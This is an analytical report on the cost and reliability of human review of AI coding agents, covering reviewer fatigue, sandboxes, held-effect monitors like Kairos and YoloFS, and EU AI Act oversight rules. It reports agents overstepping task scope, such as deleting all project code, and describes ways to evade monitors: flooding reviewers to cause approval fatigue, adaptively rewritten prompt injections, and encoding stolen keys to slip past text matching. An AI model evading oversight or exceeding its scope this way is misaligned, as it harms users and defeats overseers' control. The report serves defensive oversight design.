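Reviewing every call could take longer than the work itself. Richards and colleagues found an average of 45.6 calls per session, so 10,000 calls would make up about 219 sessions. If each session lasted 8.1 minutes, the agents would finish in about 30 hours, 12 hours less than the person needs to read their requests.

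### Waiting and interruptions

The agent also has to wait until somebody notices a request. The best available guide to this wait is the pause before a user's next message in the sessions Zhu and colleagues studied. The median pause was 1.4 minutes and the mean was 46.7. If each of the 720 requests waited 1.4 minutes, the agents would lose 17 hours. At the mean, they would lose 560 hours on all the requests, or 2.3 hours on just the three referred cases. People probably respond to approval prompts faster than that, at least while they are at their desks.

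The longer an agent has been working when it prompts for approval, the less likely the user is to be at their desk. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds at a stretch, and few users will have left by then. But the longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. If a prompt appears halfway through one of those, the user will often be busy with something else or gone.

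After each review, a user who was busy with something else needs time to get back to it. Assuming this takes 2 minutes, 720 interruptions add 24 hours, eight times as long as the reading. Even at 30 seconds each, they would add 6 hours. A full-time reviewer doesn't lose this time, but knows less about what each user wanted.

The evidence on how interruptions affect output is indirect. Vorwerck reports that Claude has worked nine times longer between interruptions since auto mode replaced the previous default. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. Those users were not randomly assigned to auto mode, and the most productive developers may have adopted it first, so fewer interruptions may explain only part of the 25%.

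Many users avoid interruptions by weakening the check. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allow almost anything. As a result, people don't spend all the hours that manual approval would take.

### Staffing for 30,000 agents

For a large number of agents, the number of people who must be reviewing at any moment is:

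reviewers = agents × actions per minute × escalation rate × seconds per decision ÷ 60

The table assumes 30,000 agents, one action per minute and 15 seconds per decision.

| Share of actions that a person reviews | Reviewers at once | Agents per reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7,500 | 4 |
| 7.2% (all requests to leave the sandbox) | 540 | 56 |
| 0.03% (cases left after model review) | 2 to 3 | about 13,000 |

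Filling 540 seats around the clock with people who work 40 hours a week would take about 2,270 staff, without allowing for holidays and breaks. Even that is too few, because requests arrive unevenly. If one reviewer serves 50 agents and their requests keep the reviewer busy 90% of the time, the standard formula for a queue with random arrivals gives an average wait of 2.25 minutes before the reviewer starts reading. Each agent sends a request about every 14 minutes, so it would spend roughly 15% of its time waiting. With 28 agents per reviewer, the wait before reading falls to about 15 seconds, but the operator needs nearly twice as many reviewers.

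The number of agents is realistic. In September 2026, Anthropic published data on its own agents in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic's monitoring analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month.

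These figures also allow a check on the assumed speed. Running 30,000 agents throughout August adds up to 1.34 billion agent-minutes, so a billion decisions is about 0.75 per agent per minute. At that rate, 7.2% escalation would occupy about 400 reviewers instead of 540. A coding agent in the middle of a task is much faster, making 46 calls in 8.1 minutes, or 5.6 a minute, and 30,000 such agents would need about 3,000 reviewers. The rates may differ because Anthropic's agents spend much of their time waiting for long jobs, or because a "decision" covers more than one tool call.

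Anthropic employs far fewer than 400 people for this. An automated monitor checks every action before it runs, usually within seconds, and blocks about one in 47,000. A second system reads transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a person, or roughly one for every 4.5 million decisions. Assuming each case takes half an hour, reviewing all 50 would take 25 hours a week.

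The small workload is weak evidence of how much the monitor misses. The monitor blocks actions at roughly 1/200 of the rate at which auto mode blocked harmless calls in Anthropic's March test. It may be more accurate, or it may stop only the most serious actions and let more of the others through.

Some supervision happens outside approval requests. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, cites Anthropic's figures on "meta work", which includes managing other agents, building monitors and checking output. This work rose from 10% to 22% of the company's agent sessions in six months. The category is broader than supervision, and the figures come from one company.

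### A reviewer who gets tired

The staffing formula treats the last decision of the day as being as good as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops that assumption and models a reviewer whose reliability falls with use:

r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

Here *l* is the number of reviews the person has done, *C* is their capacity, and *r* is the chance that they catch a dangerous action. They catch every dangerous action in their first *C* reviews. Each further review lowers *r* by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

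| Reviews done | Chance of catching danger, C = 25 | Chance of catching danger, C = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 50% | 100% |
| 65 | 20% | 70% |
| 75 | 20% | 50% |
| 90 or more | 20% | 20% |

Turan paired this reviewer with an automatic guard, using 125 actions by coding agents. The guard uses fixed rules and a language model to give each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run without review, and the rest go to the reviewer. A dangerous action can therefore get through if the guard scores it too low or a tired reviewer approves it. Lowering the threshold reduces the guard's misses but increases the reviewer's.

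| Capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions missed at that rate | Missed when the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, the best escalation rate is 80 of the 125 actions. Escalating the other 45 as well would catch a few dangerous actions that the guard had scored too low. But it would also put more reviews ahead of the other dangerous actions, so the reviewer would reach more of them after dropping to 20%.

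Turan states that this is a modelling result. It follows from the assumed curve, since a reviewer who never tired would always catch more by reviewing more. The low miss rates also depend on a reviewer who makes no mistakes at first, and Turan notes that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh.

The 125 actions are a narrow basis too. One person chose mostly hard cases and labelled them. When Turan had a language model relabel them in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). The model labelled 87 actions safe in the pragmatic role, but only 45 in the cautious role.

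Of the 125 actions, 83 (66%) counted as dangerous, so a best escalation rate of 64–72% is unsurprising. The best rate would presumably be far lower for ordinary work, where perhaps one action in a thousand is dangerous.

The share of dangerous actions a reviewer misses also depends on where they fall in the sequence. If they were spread evenly, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 who checked all 125 actions would miss about 52% of the dangerous ones. Turan's figure is 57%, probably because more of the dangerous actions came late.

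The model also does not account for rest. A single person with a capacity of 25 who reviewed all 720 boundary requests in a row would catch about 25% of the dangerous ones. If each of the 219 sessions had its own user, each user would answer three or four requests and would not tire. So how an operator divides the requests among reviewers can matter more than each reviewer's capacity.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests moving reviewers between tasks to prevent fatigue. This would be expensive if each person could do only 25 reviews before needing a day to recover, though both figures are assumptions. The 720 requests would then need 29 people, each reviewing for about 6 minutes. The 30,000 agents, at one action a minute each, would send 3.1 million requests a day, and reviewing them would take more than 120,000 people.

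### Flooding the reviewer

An attacker can exploit a reviewer's fatigue by burying one malicious action among many harmless ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. Turan simulated such an attack on a reviewer with a capacity of 25.

A cautious guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. With a higher threshold, the guard escalated 26% of routine actions, and the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. After 250 harmless actions, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time, which matched its highest success rate against the cautious guard.

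The higher threshold helps only if the malicious action still scores above it. If an attacker disguises the action well enough to score below the threshold, the reviewer never sees the action.

### The curve against measured catch rates

Anthropic's paid testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In Turan's model, reviewers catch 100% at the start and never less than 20%, so even fresh testers did worse than the model's most exhausted reviewer. People who had to review every action in the studies by Hossain and colleagues and by Yan were more attentive, but they still caught only 45–76% of the bad ones, and each person made at most 18 decisions.

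The relative decline fits better. The testers lost about 70% of their initial catch rate, and Turan's reviewer eventually loses 80%, but two points aren't enough to confirm the shape of the curve.

If the reviewer catches only 17% of dangerous actions when fresh and tires in the same proportions, every catch rate in the model shrinks by the same factor. The best escalation rate therefore stays the same, but misses rise sharply. The table uses a capacity of 25.

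| Catch rate when fresh | Missed at 64% escalation | Missed at full escalation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (Turan) | 42% | 57% |
| 76% (best prompt of Hossain and colleagues) | 56% | 67% |
| 17% (Anthropic's testers, early in a session) | 90% | 93% |

If reviewers performed like the testers, choosing the best escalation rate would catch only about 3 more dangerous actions in 100. Raising the catch rate of fresh reviewers from 17% to 76% would catch 34 more. If these figures held in real work, an operator would gain more from a prompt that explains the consequences than from a carefully tuned escalation threshold.

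Operators could fit the curve to their own reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether people disagree with the agent less often as they tire. Operators would still need planted requests to rule out other causes of a drop in disagreement. Waiting for an accident is a poor test because reviewers can be overloaded long before anything visibly fails, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out.

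### The cost of four designs

The final comparison covers the same 10,000 actions, and most of its inputs are assumptions or come from a different setting:

- Ten of the actions are dangerous. Two of them happen inside the sandbox, such as deleting project files, and eight are among the 720 requests to leave it. Both numbers are invented.
- Every design uses one Docker container per session and rule checks in both a gateway and the kernel. At 0.57 seconds per container and up to 26 milliseconds per action, these take about 6 minutes in total.
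- The reviewing model takes 11.5 seconds per request, as long as an average agent step. It costs 2.4 to 17.2 cents, depending on the cache, at the example prices for Claude Fable 5.2. It misses 17% of dangerous requests, as auto mode did in March, and the user makes the right decision in the three referred cases.
- A person takes 15 seconds per decision and loses another 2 minutes if it interrupts other work. Somebody who reviews everything does nothing else, so there is nothing to interrupt.
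- The better human catch rate is the 45% that Hossain and colleagues measured with a short description. The worse one comes from Anthropic's testers, 17% for a few requests per session and 13.6% for review of every action.

The table leaves out the time agents spend waiting for a person, extra model turns after a refusal, and the work of writing rules.

| Design | Machine time added | Model-review cost | Human time | Dangerous actions missed, out of 10 |
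|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox only, with all 720 requests refused | 6 min | none | none | 2 |
| Model review of the 720 requests | 2.4 h | $17–124 | 45 s, or 7 min with interruptions | 3.4 |
| Human review of the 720 requests | 6 min | none | 3 h, or 27 h with interruptions | 6.4–8.6 |
| Human review of all 10,000 actions | 6 min | none | 42 h | 5.5–8.6 |

The sandbox misses the fewest dangerous actions because it also refuses 712 harmless requests, and many tasks would fail without those requests. For example, Codex's default mode would refuse `pip install requests` because it needs the network. If each refusal caused one extra model turn, the agents would lose another 2.3 hours.

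The result for model review depends on the three referred cases. If all three were dangerous and users approved them as often as the testers did, misses would rise from 3.4 to about 5.9.

Human review looks much better with the best prompt from Hossain and colleagues. At a catch rate of 76%, a person who reviewed every action would miss 2.4 dangerous ones, fewer than the model would. But the review would take 92 hours, and the person would have to stay as attentive for 10,000 decisions as the volunteers were for 12.

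The share of dangerous actions that happen inside the sandbox matters just as much. If five of the ten happened inside, model review of the boundary requests would miss 5.9 of the ten, while human review of every action would miss 5.5 at the 45% catch rate. OpenAI's count doesn't show how many of the 9,280 unreviewed actions were harmful.

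## Which actions should wait for a person

At the catch rates measured with ordinary prompts, a person who reviewed all 10,000 actions in the comparison above would still have missed more than half of the dangerous ones. It makes more sense for people to review only a few actions, but somebody has to choose them before anyone knows which are dangerous. An operator can sort actions by the damage they could do, let work inside a sandbox run without review, approve a plan instead of each step, or hold back the effects of several actions and review them together.

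### Sorting actions by reversibility and reach

Two properties matter most: whether anyone can undo the action, and how far its effects spread. A simple scheme could combine them like this:

| | Affects only the project | Affects other files, people or systems |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Edit a file that git tracks: run it | Open a draft pull request: run it and check later |
| Hard to undo | Delete a file that has no backup: ask | Send an email or pay an invoice: ask |

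Singapore's model governance framework for AI agents calls for human approval in similar cases: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits that the user has set. Auto mode also sorts actions partly this way, by letting the agent read, search and edit inside the project without review. These actions are a large share of a coding agent's calls, so skipping their review avoids many decisions.

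File misuse reports collected by Zhong and colleagues suggest that both properties are worth checking. In 207 of the 290 reports, an agent had done harm or somebody had demonstrated an attack. Of these, 42% involved harm outside the project, such as damage to system files or leaked secrets. Where the outcome was known, the user could recover easily in 31% of cases and with considerable effort in 29%. In the other 40%, some or all of the data was permanently lost.

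But a rule can't determine from a command alone whether its effect is reversible. If an agent overwrites a source file that the user committed to git that morning, the user can restore it in seconds. Without a commit or a backup, the same command destroys the work. Somebody also has to notice the damage before it can be undone. Most users in the reports noticed at once, but 10% found out later and 8% never did (again counting only reports where this was known).

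A sorting scheme should treat reading a secret, such as a password, as irreversible. Reading a file seems safe, but exposing a secret to an agent can't be undone, and leaked secrets account for 17% of the 207 cases.

Sorting also misses harm that builds up over several acceptable steps, as in the invoice example.

### Letting work inside a sandbox run freely

An agent in a sandbox needs approval only to go beyond the limits the operator has set. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use of Claude Code. If each of the 17 or so shell commands in an average session had required a prompt, an 84% cut would leave about three. At 15 seconds per prompt, the user would spend about 40 seconds on approvals instead of more than 4 minutes.

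The 84% figure counts only prompts, so it doesn't show how many of the commands that no longer need a prompt were dangerous. An agent can still delete every file that the sandbox lets it change.

A sandbox can also be too strict. Zhong and colleagues found that the sandbox didn't suit the work in 41 of the 290 reports. Some sandboxes blocked test suites, builds or access to the graphics processor. The harness then offered to run the command again without the sandbox, and users who saw this offer repeatedly sometimes switched the sandbox off altogether.

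An agent's request to run a command outside its sandbox is hard to judge. Zhong and colleagues gave several agents 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. In one, `make package` built a software package and then deleted the source code. Codex ran the commands in its sandbox, hit a restriction and asked to run them outside so that it could finish. The user would have seen the command but not that it would delete the source code.

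The connections a sandbox permits are another weakness, since an agent that needs GitHub for its work can also send a secret there. Anthropic has put most of its engineering effort into limiting what its agents can do, and acknowledges that many of its most surprising security failures involved those limits. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that these failures occurred at the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts and along permitted routes out of the sandbox. Anthropic revised its designs in response.

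### Approving a plan once

A user can approve a plan at the start and then let the agent carry it out, so one decision replaces dozens. People seem to engage with plans, since Claude Code users reject 39% of them.

The approval covers only what the agent wrote down, though. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, but the agent may do something else. In 50 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the agent went beyond the scope of its task. One user told an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code. In 28 reports, the harness dropped the user's instructions from the model's context when it shortened a long session. The same could presumably happen to an approved plan, and the agent would continue without it.

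Software can hold the agent to its plan, but this makes the agent much less useful. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a program and runs it under fixed rules about where data may go. On AgentDojo, CaMeL cut the share of prompt injections that succeeded from 47.0% to 0.2%, but it also cut the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 82.7% to 38.0%.

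Open-ended work is harder still, because the agent discovers what it has to do along the way. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 such tasks, agents completed 6.7% of the harmless tasks with Progent, which derives its rules from the user's request, and 53.3% without it. The tests had no user who could approve an exception. In practice, users could approve exceptions that let agents finish many of these tasks, but they would then be answering prompts again.

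### Holding effects until someone can judge them

Reviewers often have to decide before the evidence exists. Suppose an online guide tells an agent to install a *pre-commit hook*, a script that git runs before every commit. Many projects use such hooks, so refusing this one could break a legitimate set-up. But this hook sends the user's private key to an attacker, which becomes clear only when it runs.

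Hempel and colleagues built Kairos to delay the decision until then. It works as follows:

1. The agent runs in a microVM. Its changes to the project folder and its network requests can leave only through a monitor on the host.
2. The monitor compares each effect with the operator's policy. It refuses anything that a rule forbids. It releases an effect if the values that direct it, such as a web address or a recipient, came from a trusted source and the policy allows the data to go to that target.
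3. The monitor holds everything else. A held file change goes into a copy of the folder that only the agent uses. A held request waits at the monitor, and the agent receives a stand-in reply.
4. The agent carries on, and its next steps provide more evidence.
5. Before a held effect becomes final, a reviewer reads the user's task, the held effects and the steps that led to them, and releases or refuses each effect. The reviewer in the tests was a language model, but a person could do the same job.
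6. After a refusal, Kairos discards the held changes and tells the agent. It can't remove them from the agent's context, so without this message the agent would assume that they had taken effect.

In the example, the agent installs the hook in its private copy and then makes a commit. The hook runs and tries to send the key, the policy blocks the request, and the reviewer discards the hook.

On AgentDojo, Kairos reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed about as many harmless tasks as before (85.1%, compared with 82.7%). Much of that completion rate depended on holding effects instead of refusing them. When Hempel and colleagues made Kairos refuse everything it would otherwise have held, the agent completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks, and attacks succeeded about as often.

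In harmless runs, the policy released 83% of effects by itself. The model decided on the other 17% and released all but one. A human reviewer in the model's place would spend hours approving almost everything, and Anthropic's testers became less careful in that situation.

The attack results have a large limitation, because the 2.7% measures only Kairos's decisions, not the complete system. AgentDojo only simulates its tools, so Hempel and colleagues connected Kairos's decision process to the simulation and left out the microVM and the real network. Their policy could also use the names of tools and arguments, which the monitor on a real machine doesn't receive.

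Attacks succeed more often when the attacker adapts them to the defence. On another benchmark, a model rewrote each injection up to six times to get past the defence, and 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The successful attacks targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, so the reviewer treated the attacker's text as part of what the user wanted.

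Holding effects also disrupts the agent's work. Under attack, the agent completed 37.1% of AgentDyn's open-ended tasks with Kairos and 55.5% without it. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their usual success rate, but those that continued past two or more kept 62%. Releasing one effect doesn't release later ones. If the agent finds a supplier's address in an email, Kairos holds each message to that address separately.

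The prototype can keep only one group of held effects open at a time, so the reviewer must decide on that group before another effect can be held. In a busy session, the reviewer may therefore have to decide before the revealing step has happened.

### What holding costs

Hempel and colleagues timed a cycle of creating, writing, saving, reading and deleting a small file. Kairos added an average of 9.62 milliseconds per cycle, or about 1.9 milliseconds per operation. It added 1.15 milliseconds to each permitted network request. Reviews by the model used 17.7% more tokens in harmless runs and 33.6% more under attack.

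Hempel and colleagues consider the delay negligible compared with the time the model takes. That is probably true when an agent edits a few files, but at 1.9 milliseconds per file, a build that opened 10,000 project files would take 19 seconds longer. The real delay is probably shorter, because the timed cycle forced data onto the disk, which most file operations don't do.

YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues designed for agents, holds file changes inside the kernel and is much faster. Reading and writing a large file was at most 2% slower than on an ordinary Linux file system. In a realistic test of work on the Linux kernel's source code, the only noticeable delay was the 3.5 seconds it took at the end to make more than 100,000 changed files permanent. But YoloFS doesn't hold network requests.

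### One review at the end

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS after finding that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. They concluded that people were answering too many questions with too little information, so they moved most of the review to the end of the session.

YoloFS keeps all of an agent's file changes separate from the real files while the agent works. After each command, it gives the agent a list of the files that changed, and the agent can return to an earlier state if something looks wrong. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes, and only the user can decide whether to keep them.

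YoloFS interrupts the user only for accesses that it can't undo or that the user has restricted. If a malicious component tries to read a private key during `cargo build`, the prompt names the key file instead of the build command. The user can also refuse all later attempts to read that file, whatever command makes them.

In 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 user decisions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it. It completed 99% of the tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it. Nearly all of the reduction came from work inside the project, where prompts fell from 0.8 per task to none. For files outside the project, they fell only from 1.1 to 0.9. Each task was a single operation, and an automated test program answered the prompts, choosing "don't ask again" whenever it could. The numbers could be quite different in a long session with a real user.

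Zhong and colleagues also ran the 11 tasks with hidden side effects. Claude Code by itself let the damage happen in 10 of them and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it detected and reversed the damage in 8. For example, when a code checker deleted two files, the agent treated the deletion as unusual for such a tool and undid it. In the other three tasks, it accepted the damage as a normal part of the job, including when an installation script overwrote the project's settings and secrets file.

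YoloFS still held those changes for the user, so none had reached the real files. But no person took part in the test, so it doesn't show whether users would have noticed them. The test projects were also small, with at most 41 lines of code. A user who has to approve thousands of changed files at once may read them no more carefully than they would read a permission prompt.

### Effects that nobody can hold or undo

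Kairos and YoloFS cover different effects:

| Effect | YoloFS | Kairos |
|---|---|---|
| Change or delete a project file | Holds it until the user's review | Releases, refuses or holds it |
| Read a secret file | Can stop the read and ask the user | Allows the read, then checks where the data goes |
| Submit data to a server | Not covered | Releases, refuses or holds it |
| Fetch a web page | Not covered | Decides before sending |
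| Reply to the user | Not covered | Not held |

Kairos can't hold a request to fetch a page, because the agent needs the contents to continue. If the policy doesn't settle whether to allow the request, the agent has to wait while the reviewer decides on the evidence so far. Such a request can do harm too, since an attacker can get the agent to put a stolen key in the web address. `pip install requests` would also have to wait if the operator hadn't listed the package server as trusted.

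A stand-in reply works only when the agent doesn't need the real one. If the agent places an order and the next step requires the order number, Kairos can't provide a stand-in.

Kairos also detects secrets by matching text, so it would catch a stolen key in a request, but not if the agent had encoded the key first. Hempel and colleagues assume that an agent under attack won't deliberately disguise data. If it does, the monitor still checks the request but may not detect the data in it.

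### Showing the consequence of several steps

Even if few decisions reach a person, that person needs enough information to make them. Hossain and colleagues propose a prompt that shows what an action would do in combination with earlier steps. Their version, the *Cumulative Consent Ledger*, repeats the user's original restriction word for word, gives the exact action, and combines the relevant history into a short statement. The user can open the log entries behind each claim. The prompt doesn't label the action a violation, so the user still has to compare it with the restriction.

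With this new prompt, people in the study refused 75.8% of malicious actions, but its advantage over a log of the same facts could be due to chance. The prompt seemed to help most in long tasks. In 12-step workflows, people wrongly approved 13 of 60 malicious actions with the prompt and 20 of 60 with the log, though these groups are small.

The statement is only as good as the software that writes it. Hossain and colleagues tested their software separately on 120 violations and 120 harmless actions:

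| | Flagged | Passed | Not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 107 | 7 | 6 |
| Harmless actions | 5 | 113 | 2 |

The last column suggests that the software could block clear violations, allow clearly harmless actions, and send only the uncertain ones to the user with a note about what is missing. If the same rates applied to the 712 harmless requests in the earlier comparison, the software would send about 12 to the user and wrongly block another 30.

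Those rates depend on complete logs. When part of the record was missing, the software detected 64% of multi-step violations, down from 86%. Nobody has tested what happens when the statement is wrong. Users might trust a confident summary more than their own reading of the log and approve an action they would otherwise have questioned.

### Fewer approvals or better ones

Several companies have moved away from asking a person to approve every action. Microsoft told the US standards agency NIST that only uncertain or high-impact actions should go to a human reviewer. OpenAI designed Operator, an early browser agent, to ask before taking actions with real-world consequences, require the user to watch on sensitive sites such as email, and refuse some high-risk tasks. In its submission to NIST, Anthropic describes a mix of plan approval, adjustable permissions and models that pause before high-impact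 actions.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reaches a similar view in its companion report on agents. It finds that oversight of individual actions is already under strain and that people can't approve every step as agents take on longer tasks. It recommends having people decide at chosen points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. It also suggests relaxing the requirements for agents that have proved reliable.

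There is a case for reducing human review, since no realistic staff could read every request from 30,000 agents. But selective review depends on recognising which actions are uncertain or serious. If a classifier like auto mode's confidently mistakes something the user said for permission, a system that consults a person only when it is unsure won't send that action for review.

A good record is also weak evidence about rare harm. An operator who observes no harm in 3,000 actions can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the rate of harm is below about one in 1,000, which is the rate of dangerous actions in the earlier comparison.

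*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* puts more of the blame on design. Users must supervise the agent while doing their own work. They receive a fast stream of plans, tool calls and explanations, organized around what the agent is doing rather than what a person needs to judge it. The paper calls for interfaces that help people regain an understanding of the situation, deliberate pauses at important moments, and training that maintains their skills.

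This is also an argument against just asking a person less often. The paper cites the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared they are when it fails. A person who decides on three difficult cases a month may have forgotten how the system works. Much of the evidence for this loss of skill comes from other kinds of automation and from uses of AI such as essay writing, so it is uncertain how quickly people who supervise agents would lose their skills.

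Reducing the number of approval prompts didn't by itself improve decisions in Yan's experiment. Better information improved decisions in the study by Hossain and colleagues, but it doubled the time per decision. That extra time is practical only if operators ask about far fewer actions, so the proposals for fewer prompts and better information depend on each other.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

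Article 14 applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. A coding agent generally isn't high-risk just because it can run commands.

Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, watch for anomalies, and stay aware that people tend to trust machines too much. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output and stop the system. Oversight measures should match the system's risk, context and autonomy.

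None of this generally requires a person to approve each action. The Act comes closest in its rule on remote biometric identification, for example by camera in a public place. That rule generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, an operator could combine automatic checks, human approval for selected actions and a way to stop the agent. Hempel and colleagues suggest a monitor like Kairos would help, because it records every effect and gives a person a chance to intervene, but they add that compliance depends on the whole deployment.

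The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it shortly beforehand. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules.
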